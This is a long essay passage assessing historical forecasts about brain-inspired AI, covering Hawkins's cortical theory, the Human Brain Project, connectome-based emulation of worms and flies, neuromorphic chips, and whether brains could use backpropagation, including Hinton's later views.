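Language models learn grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning by predicting the next word fragment. So Hawkins seems to have been right that a system can acquire much of what we call intelligence by learning to predict. *On Intelligence* also argued that machines should do this by imitating how the cortex is organized, but transformers don't. They learn by backpropagation, and most keep their weights fixed after training. *On Intelligence, Chapter by Chapter* (2026), an engineer's rereading of the book, calls it right about the brain and "almost certainly wrong" about how to engineer a machine.

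The people who built language models had the idea of prediction before Hawkins's *On Intelligence* came out in 2004. Claude Shannon was measuring how well people guess the next letter of a text around 1950, Jeffrey Elman trained a recurrent network to predict the next word in 1990, and Yoshua Bengio and colleagues published a neural language model in 2003. Shane Legg recommended Hawkins's book as "a fun read" to a reader of his blog post *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, shortly before he cofounded the AI company DeepMind. He added that "there isn't anything very original" in it, and that its value lay in introducing these ideas to people outside neuroscience.

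That may understate its influence. Andrew Ng, who helped found the Google Brain research group, had largely given up on human-like AI until he came across the idea of a single cortical algorithm, which Hawkins had done much to popularize. The idea encouraged Ng to look for one general learning method, but the networks his group then built used backpropagation and nothing from HTM.

### Hawkins's reply

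Hawkins doesn't accept that language models have settled the matter. One chapter of his 2021 book, *A Thousand Brains*, is titled "Why There Is No 'I' in AI". When Numenta announced the separate nonprofit in 2025, he still described the project's goal as an entirely new form of AI. He and his colleagues argue that current systems learn passively from enormous datasets, while an animal learns continually, from few examples, by moving around and seeing what happens.

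This is a fair description of what today's systems lack, and it matters most for robots, which can't learn a sense of touch from text. It works less well as a defense of the whole theory. Hawkins holds that the cortex uses reference frames for everything, including mathematics, and Leadholm and colleagues point out that children learn about objects by handling them before they use that knowledge to make sense of language. Language models started with language and still became good enough at mathematics and physics to solve open problems. Perhaps they have developed something like reference frames internally, but if so, they learned them from text through backpropagation, without a body or hand-designed columns.

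### Verdicts

Hawkins's claim that prediction would be central to intelligent machines *held up*. He argued that a system must learn the structure of the world to predict it, and this is a large part of why language models work, though developers now also train them in other ways.

Hawkins was right in his short-term hopes for speech recognition, vision and smart cars, but wrong about the reason. All three improved enormously, mostly because of the neural networks he had dismissed.

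The forecast that intelligent machines would follow from a new theory of the cortex *failed* for language, mathematics and programming, where machines became very capable without one. It is *unresolved* for robots and for learning throughout a system's life. Monty's results make the idea worth pursuing, but they come from still objects in a simulator. The real test will be whether such a system can handle things in an ordinary kitchen better than conventionally trained robots can.

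## The Human Brain Project and attempts to simulate a brain

Hawkins wanted engineers to learn the principles of the cortex and build machines that follow them. Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, proposed copying the brain instead. If a computer reproduced a human brain in enough detail, it ought to think, whether or not anybody understood why. Copying seemed to require only measurement and computing power, but the measurements turned out to be extremely hard to make.

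### Markram's promise

In a 2009 TED talk, Markram said of simulating a human brain, "We can do it within 10 years." According to Scientific American's *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong—and How to Fix It*, he suggested that the model might be conscious and promised to send a hologram to talk to the audience after ten years. He also expected the work to produce robots with cognitive skills and possibly intelligence.

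Markram began by modeling rat brains in the Blue Brain Project, which he founded in 2005. In 2015, when six of Markram's ten years had passed, the project published its best-known result. *Reconstruction and simulation of neocortical microcircuitry* describes a model of 0.29 cubic millimeters of rat cortex, with about 31,000 neurons, 8 million connections and 37 million synapses (two connected neurons usually share several). A human brain has 2.8 million times as many neurons.

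Nobody had traced those 37 million synapses in a real rat. Markram's team placed digital neurons of 55 types at realistic densities, and a program formed synapses where their branches overlapped, within limits taken from real tissue. The simulation reproduced the results of a range of laboratory experiments, which was an achievement. But *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) points out that very different settings can produce similar activity, so a match doesn't show that the model works the way the tissue does. Blue Brain's later model had 4.2 million neurons, but its wiring was still inferred.

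### What happened to the Human Brain Project

In 2013 the European Union chose Markram's plan as one of two research "flagships". Bio-IT World's *Human Brain Project Faces Growing Skepticism from Neuroscientists* (2014) put the budget at €1.19 billion over ten years, with 113 partner organizations, and described the central aim as simulating the human brain on a computer.

On July 7, 2014, 154 neuroscientists protested against the Human Brain Project in an open letter to the European Commission, which more than 800 eventually signed. The letter, quoted in Science|Business' *Brainstorm* (2014), called it "not a well-conceived or implemented project". The project's leaders had angered many researchers by cutting cognitive and systems neuroscience, which study what the brain's circuits are for. Critics also argued that copying a computer's hardware atom by atom would reveal little about its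 software. That is a strong objection to the project as neuroscience but a weaker one to building AI this way, because a perfect copy of a computer would run the software even if nobody understood it.

Physics Today's *Changes on the horizon for Europe's Human Brain Project* (2015) reported that the board voted in February 2015 to disband the three-person executive committee. A mediation committee of 27 scientists, two of whom dissented, agreed with the critics on almost every point, and the project shifted toward data and software tools. It ended in September 2023 at a cost of about €600 million, roughly half the announced sum. The project produced a detailed brain atlas and a shared computing platform but did not simulate a human brain.

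Scientific American mostly blamed the Human Brain Project's troubles on the way the EU awards and supervises such grants. Better management would have avoided the revolt against the project, but it could not have produced a simulated human brain by 2019, because nobody had the necessary data.

### What a simulation needs

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a *simulation*, which only has to match a brain's outputs, from an *emulation*, which produces them by the same internal process. They give the example of a language model trained on a person's diary. The model might imitate the writer well, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably invent one.

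An emulation starts with a wiring map, or *connectome*. Technicians cut a preserved brain into slices tens of nanometers thick and photograph each one with an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. This method works, but it is slow and expensive for brains larger than an insect's.

To simulate a brain from the map, researchers also need the properties of its cells. The photographs show how many synapses join two neurons, but very little about how strong those synapses are. They have to measure these properties in living tissue, and nobody has yet recorded 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once.

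Next come the equations. A common choice is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron:

τ × dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + I

Here V is the cell's voltage, V₀ is its resting level, I is the input from other neurons, and τ sets how quickly the voltage leaks back to rest. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and V resets. More detailed models divide each cell into compartments and include the channels that let charged particles through. Researchers don't know how much detail is enough, and most models leave out learning.

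The map isn't enough because the number of synapses doesn't determine whether a neuron fires. Suppose neurons A and B fire together, and A has 10 synapses onto neuron C while B has 4. Each synapse shifts C's voltage by one unit, and C fires at 10 units. If A and B both excite C, it receives 14 units and fires. If B inhibits C instead, C receives 10 − 4 = 6 units and stays silent. If B inhibits C but A's synapses are twice as strong, C receives 20 − 4 = 16 units and fires.

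Finally, researchers have to check the model against a real brain. In 2024 a team at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion simple neurons on 14,012 graphics chips, running 65 to 119 times slower than real time. The simulated activity had a correlation of 0.75 with brain scans across the cortex. But the team had used scans to tune the model, and scans blur together hundreds of thousands of neurons. Schons writes in *Building Brains on a Computer* that the wiring was a guess extrapolated from an MRI scan of one team member's brain. The experiment shows that computers can handle a human number of neurons, but it provides almost no evidence that the model works like a human brain.

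### The worm

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a millimeter-long worm with 302 neurons. John White and colleagues published its wiring in 1986, after about 15 years of work. According to Schons, a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple digital neurons, so computing power has never been the main obstacle to a digital worm. Yet nobody has built one that does everything a real worm does.

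One reason is that much of the worm's signaling doesn't follow the wiring map. Many of its neurons send graded signals instead of all-or-none bursts, and its genes encode over 300 neuropeptides, small molecules that can influence cells without a synapse between them. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons one at a time and watched the others, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often took routes other than those the wiring suggested. As many as 40% to 50% of synaptic connections can also differ between two worms of the same age and sex.

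OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, produced a simulated worm with basic locomotion. BAAIWorm, from 2024, did better. It simulates 136 of the worm's neurons in fine detail, connects them to a body with 96 muscles, and zigzags toward food as a real worm does. But it depended on a great deal of fitting as well as the wiring map. Its makers had electrical recordings for only five representative neurons, and they used a program to adjust the synapses until the network's activity resembled recorded activity.

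Another group trained standard artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, without using the map. The networks could predict about 20 time steps of brain activity. The group estimated that predicting 180 steps would require recordings from about 8,400 worms.

Schons argues that the worm is an unfairly hard case because its head swings nearly twice its own diameter every second, and microscopes lose track of the cells. This explains some of the delay. But other animals are also hard to image. The air tubes in a fly's brain scatter light, and a human brain is far too large and deep for these microscopes.

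### The fruit fly

Flies have provided the best evidence for emulation. In 2024 the FlyWire collaboration published the wiring of a female fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned this wiring into a model with almost no fitting. Every neuron used the same leaky integrate-and-fire equation. The strength of each connection was its number of synapses times a single constant for the whole brain, positive for excitation and negative for inhibition. They set the constant using the known response of a feeding neuron to sugar. When they compared the model with experiments on real flies, 91% of its 164 predictions about feeding and grooming circuits were correct.

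That is an impressive result for a model with one adjustable number, but the simulated brain had no body, could not learn, and was inactive until someone stimulated it. Flies may also be an unusually favorable case. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) explains that brain wiring is very similar from one fly to the next and determines much of what the brain does, whereas the mammalian cortex depends more on learning.

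Press claims have gone well beyond this. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems showed a model of the fly's brain making a simulated body walk and groom. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) credits the model with "91% behavior accuracy", which appears to be Shiu's figure for a simulated brain without a body. The article does acknowledge that the simulated fly cannot form memories.

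In September 2026 researchers published a map of a male fly's whole central nervous system, including the nerve cord that controls its body. The map covers 166,700 neurons and took 44 person-years of proofreading, according to 新智元's *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！谷歌十年画出果蝇大脑，硕士生用GPT-6两天让它沙盒起飞* (2026). Within two days a graduate student had used GPT-6 Astra to connect it to the video game Minecraft. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reported that the model could play Super Mario 64. Mineault examined the demonstrations whose code he could find, and most lacked a full loop from sensing to movement. The simulated fly that played the rhythm game Beat Saber was overtrained on one track and made little use of visual input. In other projects a separate trained program produced most of the behavior, so almost any wiring would have given similar results.

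More careful work on simulating brains continues. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) produces behavior from a fly's wiring without any training. *The cyborg fly* (2026) finds that reflexes still work when engineered parts move the body, but that coordination requires substitutes for something the model lacks.

### Mice, people and the cost of a map

The largest detailed map of a mouse brain covers one cubic millimeter of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain. It contains roughly 120,000 neurons and 523 million software-detected synapses, but by January 2025 people had checked just over 1,700 of the neurons' long fibers. The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimeter, less than a millionth of a human brain, and its first release included only 104 fully checked cells.

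Cost estimates for mapping a whole mouse brain have fallen quickly. In 2023 a report for the Wellcome Trust estimated that imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million, that proofreading would cost $7 billion to $21 billion, and that the work would take up to 17 years. Schons now thinks $100 million and five years would be enough, thanks to a gel that swells the tissue, colored protein labels that tell neurons apart, and AI that does most of the proofreading.

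The projection that a mouse brain could be mapped for $100 million is ambitious. A mouse has about 70 million neurons, so $100 million allows about $1.43 per neuron. Recent zebrafish maps cost roughly $100 per neuron, about 70 times as much. Even at $1.43 per neuron, a human map would cost over $120 billion, and it would be only the first step toward a simulation.

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* considers it increasingly plausible to faithfully emulate the brains of animals with under a million neurons, such as flies and bees, within the decade for a few hundred million dollars. Both Schons and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* expect emulating a human brain to take a few decades.

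### Brain-like chips

The Human Brain Project also paid for *neuromorphic* chips, which imitate how neurons communicate. The usual argument for them is that a brain runs on about 20 watts. Ordinary processors spend much of their energy moving numbers to and from memory, while a neuromorphic chip keeps memory beside its artificial neurons. These neurons do work only when a signal, or *spike*, arrives, so if few fire at once, most of the chip uses very little power.

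How efficient the brain is depends on how much computing it does. Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used to train language models, performs about 10¹⁵ low-precision FLOP/s on 700 watts. If the brain does the same amount, it is 35 times as efficient. But across the range Carlsmith considers plausible, the brain could be from a third as efficient as the H100 to 3,500 times as efficient.

The measured results were mixed:

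- IBM's TrueNorth (2014) had a million neurons and used about 70 milliwatts. It later classified 1,200 to 2,600 images a second on less than 0.3 watts, with accuracy close to the best of the time. IBM's researchers had trained those networks on conventional hardware with backpropagation and then copied them onto the chip.
- SpiNNaker, a machine at the University of Manchester, has a million small processors. In 2018 James Knight and Thomas Nowotny found that graphics chips could simulate a patch of cortex faster than SpiNNaker, with up to 14 times less energy. Better software later brought SpiNNaker up to real time.
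- Intel's Loihi (2018) used about 100 times less energy than a graphics chip to recognize a spoken keyword, but only about five times less than a small conventional chip built for such jobs. Intel's own 2021 survey found little or no benefit for ordinary deep networks, and large gains for some networks with sparse activity and loops.

A fly's brain is well suited to simulation on specialized hardware. In 2025, researchers fitted the FlyWire map of a fly's brain onto 12 Loihi 2 chips, and *FPGAFly* (2026) runs a simulation based on the larger map of a male fly on a single reprogrammable chip.

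Developers trained the leading models on graphics chips partly because these chips multiply matrices quickly. They can also fetch a weight from memory once and use it on many examples, so they move less data per calculation. Backpropagation calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the output, which is difficult with the spiking neurons on neuromorphic chips because a small change usually makes no difference to whether a neuron fires. Developers could also buy graphics chips in quantity, with mature software, years before neuromorphic chips were available outside the laboratory.

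Electricity was a smaller expense than the argument implied. DeepSeek trained V3 in about 2.8 million chip-hours. At 700 watts per chip, that is about 2 million kilowatt-hours, or $200,000 at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. DeepSeek valued the chip time at $5.6 million, so a chip that used no power would have saved about 4%. Energy matters more now that data centers strain power grids, but a replacement for graphics chips would still have to match them at training.

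### Whether emulation would come first

In 2008 Anders Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a roadmap for whole brain emulation. They gave no single date for achieving it because they didn't know how much detail an emulation would need. They estimated that a $1 million computer could simulate a human brain using simple spiking neurons by 2019, and in much more electrical detail by 2033. The 2019 date was too early, but hardware has come much closer to the roadmap than biological data has.

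In his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, Robin Hanson expected brain emulations within about a century, probably before any other kind of human-level AI. AI researchers had told him that in 20 years their fields had come perhaps 5% to 10% of the way to human-level ability, which implied another two to four centuries. He thought emulation needed only better scanners, better cell models and faster computers.

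Cell models were the weak point in Hanson's forecast, because working out which details of a neuron matter is a research problem like the ones he thought would hold back ordinary AI, whereas scanners and computers improve fairly predictably. The worm's wiring map was already 30 years old by 2016, and researchers still couldn't use it to simulate the worm faithfully. Hanson's estimate for AI also assumed that progress would continue at its past rate, at a time when deep learning was speeding it up.

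By 2026 emulation had come to depend on AI. Image-recognition networks trace the neurons in new brain maps, and the researchers who built the untrained fly model used Claude to write some of their code. Schons took up the subject partly in the hope that emulations would make AI safer by giving it human ways of thinking, but is now less sure because AI is advancing so fast.

### Verdicts

Markram's forecast of a simulated human brain within ten years failed. The expectation that brain simulation would lead to intelligent machines in that time also failed, since none of the leading AI systems came from it. Whether a faithful emulation of a human brain would think is unresolved, because nobody has come close to building one.

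Hanson's forecast that brain emulation would arrive before AGI is also unresolved, but only because people still disagree about whether AGI has arrived. For emulation to come first now, AI progress would have to stall for decades.

The argument that brain-like chips use less energy held up for small tasks with sparse activity, but it failed as a prediction of which hardware would train the most capable AI.

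## The objection that brains cannot use backpropagation

Most of the simulated worms and flies could not learn, and researchers still don't know exactly how experience changes the synapses in a real brain. Artificial networks have had a good learning rule since 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published their paper on backpropagation. Some neuroscientists objected almost immediately that backpropagation could never work in a brain. This seemed to suggest that AI based on it would eventually get stuck, since the brain, the only known example of human-level intelligence, learned some other way.

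### Backpropagation on a small network

When a network gives a wrong answer, the training program has to work out how much each weight contributed to the error. Take a network with one input, two hidden units and one output. The input is x = 1. The weights into the hidden units are w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1, and the weights from them to the output are v₁ = 3 and v₂ = −1. To keep the arithmetic short, each unit passes on its sum unchanged:

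h₁ = 2 × 1 = 2 and h₂ = 1 × 1 = 1

y = 3 × 2 + (−1) × 1 = 5

Suppose the right answer is t = 4. A common measure of the error is the loss, L = ½(y − t)², which changes at a rate of y − t = 1 as y changes. For the output weights, the program multiplies this by the activity of each hidden unit, which gives 2 for v₁ and 1 for v₂. For w₁ it uses the chain rule from calculus, multiplying the effects along the path from the weight to the loss:

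∂L/∂w₁ = ∂L/∂y × ∂y/∂h₁ × ∂h₁/∂w₁ = (y − t) × v₁ × x = 1 × 3 × 1 = 3

The same calculation for w₂ gives 1 × (−1) × 1 = −1. The program then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss. If it multiplies each result by 0.05 and subtracts that from the corresponding weight, w₁ falls to 1.85, w₂ rises to 1.05, v₁ falls to 2.9 and v₂ falls to −1.05. The output is now about 4.26, so one step has removed almost three quarters of the error. In a deeper network, the program repeats the multiplication one layer at a time, from the output back to the input.

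These rates of change are together called the gradient, and using them to adjust the weights so that the error falls is called gradient descent. A program could also find the gradient by nudging each weight separately and running the network again, but a network with m weights would need m extra runs. *Backprop Diffusion is Biologically Plausible* (2019) points out that the number of operations would grow with m², whereas for backpropagation it grows only with m. For a network with 100 billion weights, backpropagation therefore needs billions of times fewer operations.

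### Why a brain would find this difficult

The formula for w₁ includes v₁, the strength of a different synapse further along. A computer program can look up v₁ in memory, but a neuron has no access to the strengths of other neurons' synapses. The error would have to come back through a separate set of connections whose strengths exactly matched those of the forward connections, even as the forward ones changed. Neuroscientists call this the weight transport problem, and Stephen Grossberg raised it in 1987.

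The error signals are also a problem. In the example, the signals for the two hidden units are +3 and −1, but a neuron can't fire a negative number of times. Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures*, counted the need for both signs among the weaker objections. They took more seriously the objection that backpropagated errors travel through the network without affecting its activity, unlike known feedback in the brain.

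Finally, backpropagation has separate phases. The network first produces an answer, then the program works backward using the activities it stored during the first phase. *Energy-Based Dynamical Models for Neurocomputation, Learning, and Optimization* (2026) points out that the brain's circuits run continuously, with no clear division between learning and using what they have learned.

Hinton spent decades looking for ways around these objections. He suggested that a neuron's firing rate could represent a feature of the input, while the *change* in that rate represented the error, which can be positive or negative. Models by Konrad Kording and later by Blake Richards relied on pyramidal neurons, the most common type in the cortex, which have two separate sets of branches for receiving signals. In these models, one set receives ordinary input and the other receives feedback about errors. These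 proposals weaken the claim that brains cannot use backpropagation, but they don't establish that brains use it or anything like it.

### What Francis Crick objected to

The most famous critic was Francis Crick, who had helped discover the structure of DNA and later became a neuroscientist. In *The recent excitement about neural networks* (1989), he wrote that recent network algorithms had seemed to promise a new way of understanding the brain, but most of the networks were "unrealistic in important respects". He thought the brain was unlikely to use backpropagation, partly because errors would apparently have to travel rapidly backward along axons, the fibers that carry a neuron's output.

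The objection was to neural networks as models of the brain. Anderson's *Biased Random-Walk Learning* quotes Crick, who acknowledged backpropagation's achievements and then asked, "But is this what the brain actually does?" He wanted "a brain-like algorithm which produces results of the same general character". So he objected to the method but treated its results as a standard for a theory of the brain to meet.

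In a 1993 interview, Web of Stories' *Interest in the brain generates many questionable theories*, Crick doubted that conventional computer programs worked much like the brain. He thought ideas from more brain-like parallel computing were likely to become "more and more useful", but added that nobody could be sure. He was mildly optimistic about the networks he had criticized, so it would be unfair to say he made a failed prediction about AI.

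In the early 1990s, Anderson made the same distinction, describing backpropagation as an engineering method that could train networks to do much more than Hebb's rule could, but that was biologically implausible. He proposed trial and error instead, in which synapses change at random and keep changing in the same direction if performance improves. This method solved small logic problems that Hebb's rule could not solve. In an ideal case with three weights, its path to the solution was on average only 39% longer than the direct route. But it becomes much less efficient with billions of weights, because a single signal of overall success or failure has to guide all of them.

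The engineering conclusion came mostly from people who were trying to build or forecast AI. Jeff Hawkins thought AI researchers had gone wrong partly because their networks were so unlike the cortex. Hinton believed for about 50 years that making AI a bit more like the brain would make it work a bit better, and he kept looking for a replacement for backpropagation, which he had helped make famous.

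### Learning rules that a brain might use

Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues found a simple answer to the weight transport problem in 2016. Their method, *feedback alignment*, sends errors back through fixed random weights. In the small network above, suppose the random weights are 1 and 2 instead of v₁ = 3 and v₂ = −1. The calculated changes are then wrong, and w₂ moves in the wrong direction. But the output still improves, from 5 to 4.71, because the output weights learn correctly. Over many examples, the forward weights gradually line up with the random ones, which makes the error signals more accurate. Hinton, who had given up for a decade on the idea that brains could do backpropagation, called this result a miracle.

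*Target propagation* sends back desired activities, or targets, instead of errors. If the hidden units in the example had had activities of 1.7 and 1.1, the output would have been exactly 4 (3 × 1.7 − 1.1). A second set of connections learns to run each layer approximately in reverse to produce such targets, and each layer adjusts its own weights to get closer to them. No neuron needs access to the strength of another neuron's synapses.

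In *predictive coding*, each layer predicts the activity of the layer below it, and separate error neurons compute the difference. A synapse changes according to the activity on either side of it. Under certain assumptions, these changes are nearly the same as backpropagation's. However, the network must pass signals back and forth many times before it settles. Beren Millidge, who worked on this method, pointed out in Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Neural Nets Finally Yield Clues to How Brains Learn* (2021) that an animal with a tiger leaping at it can't wait for 100 rounds of signaling.

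*Equilibrium propagation*, which Yoshua Bengio's group proposed in 2017, also relies on settling. The network has connections in both directions and runs until its activity stops changing. The training program then nudges the output toward the right answer and lets the network settle again. Each connection changes in proportion to

(product of the two units' activities after the nudge) − (product before it).

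If the activities go from 0.5 and 0.8 to 0.6 and 0.9, their product rises by 0.14, from 0.40 to 0.54, so the connection gets stronger. For very small nudges this gives the same gradient as backpropagation, and it uses only information available at the connection. But the standard form of the method requires the connections between two units to be equally strong in both directions, so the problem of matching weights comes back.

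Hinton's own attempt from 2022, the *forward-forward* algorithm, drops the backward pass. TechTalks' *What is the “forward-forward” algorithm, Geoffrey Hinton’s new AI technique?* describes how it learns to recognize digits. The network receives each picture once with the right label and once with a wrong one. Each layer has a "goodness" score, such as the sum of its squared activities, and adjusts its own weights to raise the score for correct pairs and lower it for incorrect ones. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the network's error rate was 1.36% after 60 passes through the data, while backpropagation reached a similar error rate after 20. Hinton thought his algorithm might be a better model of the cortex but was "unlikely to replace backpropagation for applications where power is not an issue".

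### Results on ImageNet

Almost any reasonable learning rule does well on handwritten digits. Bartunov and colleagues, who included Hinton and Lillicrap, tried feedback alignment and several kinds of target propagation on ImageNet, the photograph collection that made AlexNet famous. They also tested networks without weight sharing, to make them more like the brain.

Bartunov and colleagues called their results "largely negative". None of the biologically motivated methods could train large networks effectively on ImageNet. Al Mubasher and Awad (2026) later reported in their survey, *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, that target propagation failed on the task and feedback alignment reached only about a quarter of backpropagation's accuracy. Bartunov and colleagues thought researchers might need to improve the existing methods or find new ones. They also suggested that people might recognize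 objects so well because of something other than their learning rule, such as abilities built in by evolution.

Researchers soon closed most of the gap by letting the backward weights learn too. In the Kolen–Pollack method, the forward and backward weights receive the same adjustments, and both also shrink slightly at every step. Suppose one starts at 3 and the other at 1, and each shrinks by 10% a step. The shared adjustments don't affect the difference between them, so it falls from 2 to about 0.7 after ten steps and to about 0.01 after fifty. The backward weights end up matching the forward ones without anyone copying them. Al Mubasher and Awad give these results for two standard image-recognition networks, with one guess per picture:

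| Method | Network | ImageNet accuracy | Backpropagation on the same network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight Mirror | ResNet-50 | 76.6% | 77.1% |
| Kolen–Pollack | ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 77.1% |
| Product Feedback Alignment | ResNet-18 | 68.5% | 69.7% |
| Product Feedback Alignment, improved version | ResNet-18 | 69.3% | 69.7% |

These methods perform almost as well as backpropagation because they work in nearly the same way. They address the weight transport problem but not the others, since they still send signed errors backward through a separate channel.

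Methods that use only information available at each synapse are much further behind. One network that learned from the relative timing of spikes recognized 95% of handwritten digits. A newer method based on dendrites, the branches through which neurons receive signals, has trained several modern designs, including transformers. It was competitive on small collections of photographs and on subsets of ImageNet, but nobody has shown that it works on the full collection. Some spiking networks do very well on ImageNet, and one reached 85.65% accuracy, but their developers trained them with a version of backpropagation that treats each spike as a smooth signal.

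Al Mubasher and Awad found no strictly local method that matched backpropagation on the full ImageNet or on language models the size of GPT. They partly blame the hardware, because graphics chips suit backpropagation much better than the scattered local updates that many alternatives need. This is a reasonable explanation for why the alternatives train slowly, which also limits how many experiments researchers can run with them. It is a weaker explanation for low accuracy, because a faster chip does not help a method learn more from each example.

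### Whether the brain's learning rule could settle AI timelines

As networks trained with backpropagation became more successful, some researchers began to suggest that evolution might have found something similar. In 2020 Lillicrap, Hinton and colleagues argued that the cortex may approximate backpropagation. On their account, feedback connections change the activity of neurons, and these changes can take the place of explicit error signals.

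A LessWrong essay from early 2018, *Brains and backprop*, had already made the question central to forecasting AI. At the time, brains could still do many things that deep learning could not. Either AI needed a completely new way of learning, which the essay calls a "secret sauce", or it needed only better versions of existing methods and more computing power. Finding out how the brain learns might show which was right:

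| What neuroscientists find | What it implies for human-level AI |
|---|---|
| The brain uses backpropagation | It is probably near, since no secret sauce is likely to be missing |
| The brain could plausibly have evolved backpropagation but uses something else | It is probably far off, since the brain's method is likely to be better |
| Evolution could not have produced backpropagation | Unclear |

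The second row depends on the assumption that evolution would have found the best method if it was available. The essay illustrates the third row with the wheel, which works very well but which animals lack because there is no obvious evolutionary path to a body with a freely turning part.

Readers raised good objections in the comments. One pointed out that backpropagation is only an efficient way to calculate a gradient on a computer. A brain might follow a gradient that it calculates in some other way, so the important question would be whether it uses gradient descent. Another thought the learning rule mattered less than how a system represents knowledge, citing children, who seem to hear too little speech to work out grammar from nothing. A third, who did not argue from the brain, guessed that 20 good graduate students from 1990, given the hardware, data and ordinary software of 2017,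 could nearly match the best AI in about three years. If so, most of the progress since 1990 had come from better technology outside AI, not from new theory.

The brain's learning rule has not proved decisive, mainly because it is still unknown. *Equilibrium Propagation and Hamiltonian Inference in the Diffusive Fitzhugh-Nagumo Model* (2026) still calls how brains coordinate changes to their synapses "a major open question". When a reader later asked the essay's author for an update, the author said they had not thought about the question since and had not come across any important new evidence.

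Comparing networks with brain scans has so far revealed little about which learning rule the brain uses. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) compared convolutional networks trained with four learning rules, plus an untrained one. With larger test images, the untrained network matched the first two visual areas of the human cortex better than the one trained with backpropagation. The trained networks beat the untrained one in only one area, which responds to objects, and there backpropagation, predictive coding and spike timing were indistinguishable. A network can therefore resemble the visual cortex without having learned as the cortex does. Daniel Yamins and his colleagues tried a more promising method. They trained 1,056 networks and found that the learning rule could be identified from how a sample of units changed over time. Using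 this method on the brain would require recording from the same neurons while an animal learns.

Meanwhile, AI researchers answered much of the essay's question by building larger systems. According to *Adaptive Multi-Scale Goodness Aggregation for Forward-Forward Learning* (2026), backpropagation is still the dominant way to train networks for images and language. Networks trained with it now solve open problems in physics and do a day's programming. Besides more computing power, they needed transformers and training in long reasoning, but they did not need a new learning rule. If neuroscientists discovered that the brain uses something completely different, it would be strange to move forecasts of human-level AI decades into the future.

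### Hinton's change of mind

Hinton had worked on the forward-forward algorithm partly because he was interested in analog computers that could need far less energy than digital ones. These machines would use the physical properties of their own components instead of storing exact numbers. No two machines would be exactly alike, so the weights learned by one would be useless in another. Hinton called this "mortal computation", because the knowledge is lost when the hardware fails.

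In the spring of 2023, while thinking about analog computers, Geoffrey Hinton realized how much would be lost by using them. He described this in October at a panel recorded by MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines (CBMM, 2023). He now thought that digital systems trained with backpropagation were probably "just a better form of intelligence". He said evolution could not have produced them because they use too much energy, so people had to build them. He no longer believed that making AI more like the brain would improve it.

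Hinton's main reason was that digital models can be copied exactly, and the copies can share what they learn. Suppose two copies of a network are trained on different books. One calculates that a certain weight should rise by 0.02, and the other that it should fall by 0.01. If both raise it by the average, 0.005, they remain identical and each benefits from both books. Developers already train large models this way, on thousands of chips at once. People can only share knowledge by talking, writing and demonstrating, which Hinton compared to training one analog computer to mimic another's outputs. The abstract of his talk *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* calls this kind of education "a slow and painful process".

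Hinton argued that sharing is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person. DeepSeek's V3 figures are consistent with this. If GPT-3's 300 billion tokens would take a person 100 lifetimes to read, V3's 14.8 trillion would take about 5,000. He was also impressed by how much knowledge these models hold in relatively few weights, although a weight is not really equivalent to a synapse.

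Only part of this argument is about backpropagation. Any learning rule would allow exact copies and shared updates if it ran on digital computers. Hinton also claimed that backpropagation itself "scales much better than any procedure yet found for analog hardware". This is true, but it may partly reflect how much more work people have put into backpropagation.

One reply is that a child learns to talk after hearing a tiny fraction of the words in V3's training data, which suggests that brains have a better learning rule after all. Hinton answered that people had been comparing university students with networks that started out knowing nothing. When a large language model and a student both face a new task, he said, the difference in how many examples they need is much smaller. That is a fair point about learning a new task, but it doesn't explain why the model first needed trillions of words.

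The two sides may be talking about different things. Hinton was mostly interested in how much a system can learn in total, and his critics in how much it learns from each example. A brain has roughly 100,000 synapses for every second of its first 32 years, while V3 was trained on about 22 tokens of text for every weight. A brain therefore has far more connections relative to its experience than a language model does, so the best learning rule for one might be a poor choice for the other.

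Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and the head of DeepMind, largely agreed with Hinton at the panel. Both still gave neuroscience a lot of credit for its past contributions. Hinton said that nobody would have tried large networks of simple units without the example of the brain, and that neuroscientists had helped persuade him to adopt the simpler response function later used in AlexNet.

### Verdicts

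The argument that AI could not get far with a learning rule that brains can't use turned out to be wrong. Backpropagation trained the systems that succeeded, and no strictly local alternative has matched it on large tasks. Crick's claim was only about brains, and nobody has shown that he was wrong.

The forecast in *Brains and backprop* is *unresolved* because it depends on a discovery that neuroscientists haven't made.

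Hinton used to expect AI to work better if it were more like the brain. That prediction failed for learning rules, including his own forward-forward algorithm. He now thinks digital systems are better than brains at acquiring knowledge. That view is unresolved, because digital systems already seem able to absorb more knowledge, but people still seem to learn more from each example.

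## DeepMind's early bet on neuroscience

By the late 2000s, neuroscientists had a much better account of how animals learn from rewards than of how the cortex adjusts its connections, which is still unknown. The account of reward learning convinced Shane Legg, then a researcher at the Gatsby Unit, a theoretical neuroscience center in London, that people designing AI should pay attention to the brain. In 2010 he founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, and for most of its first decade the company treated neuroscience as a source of ideas for AI.

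### Legg's forecasts

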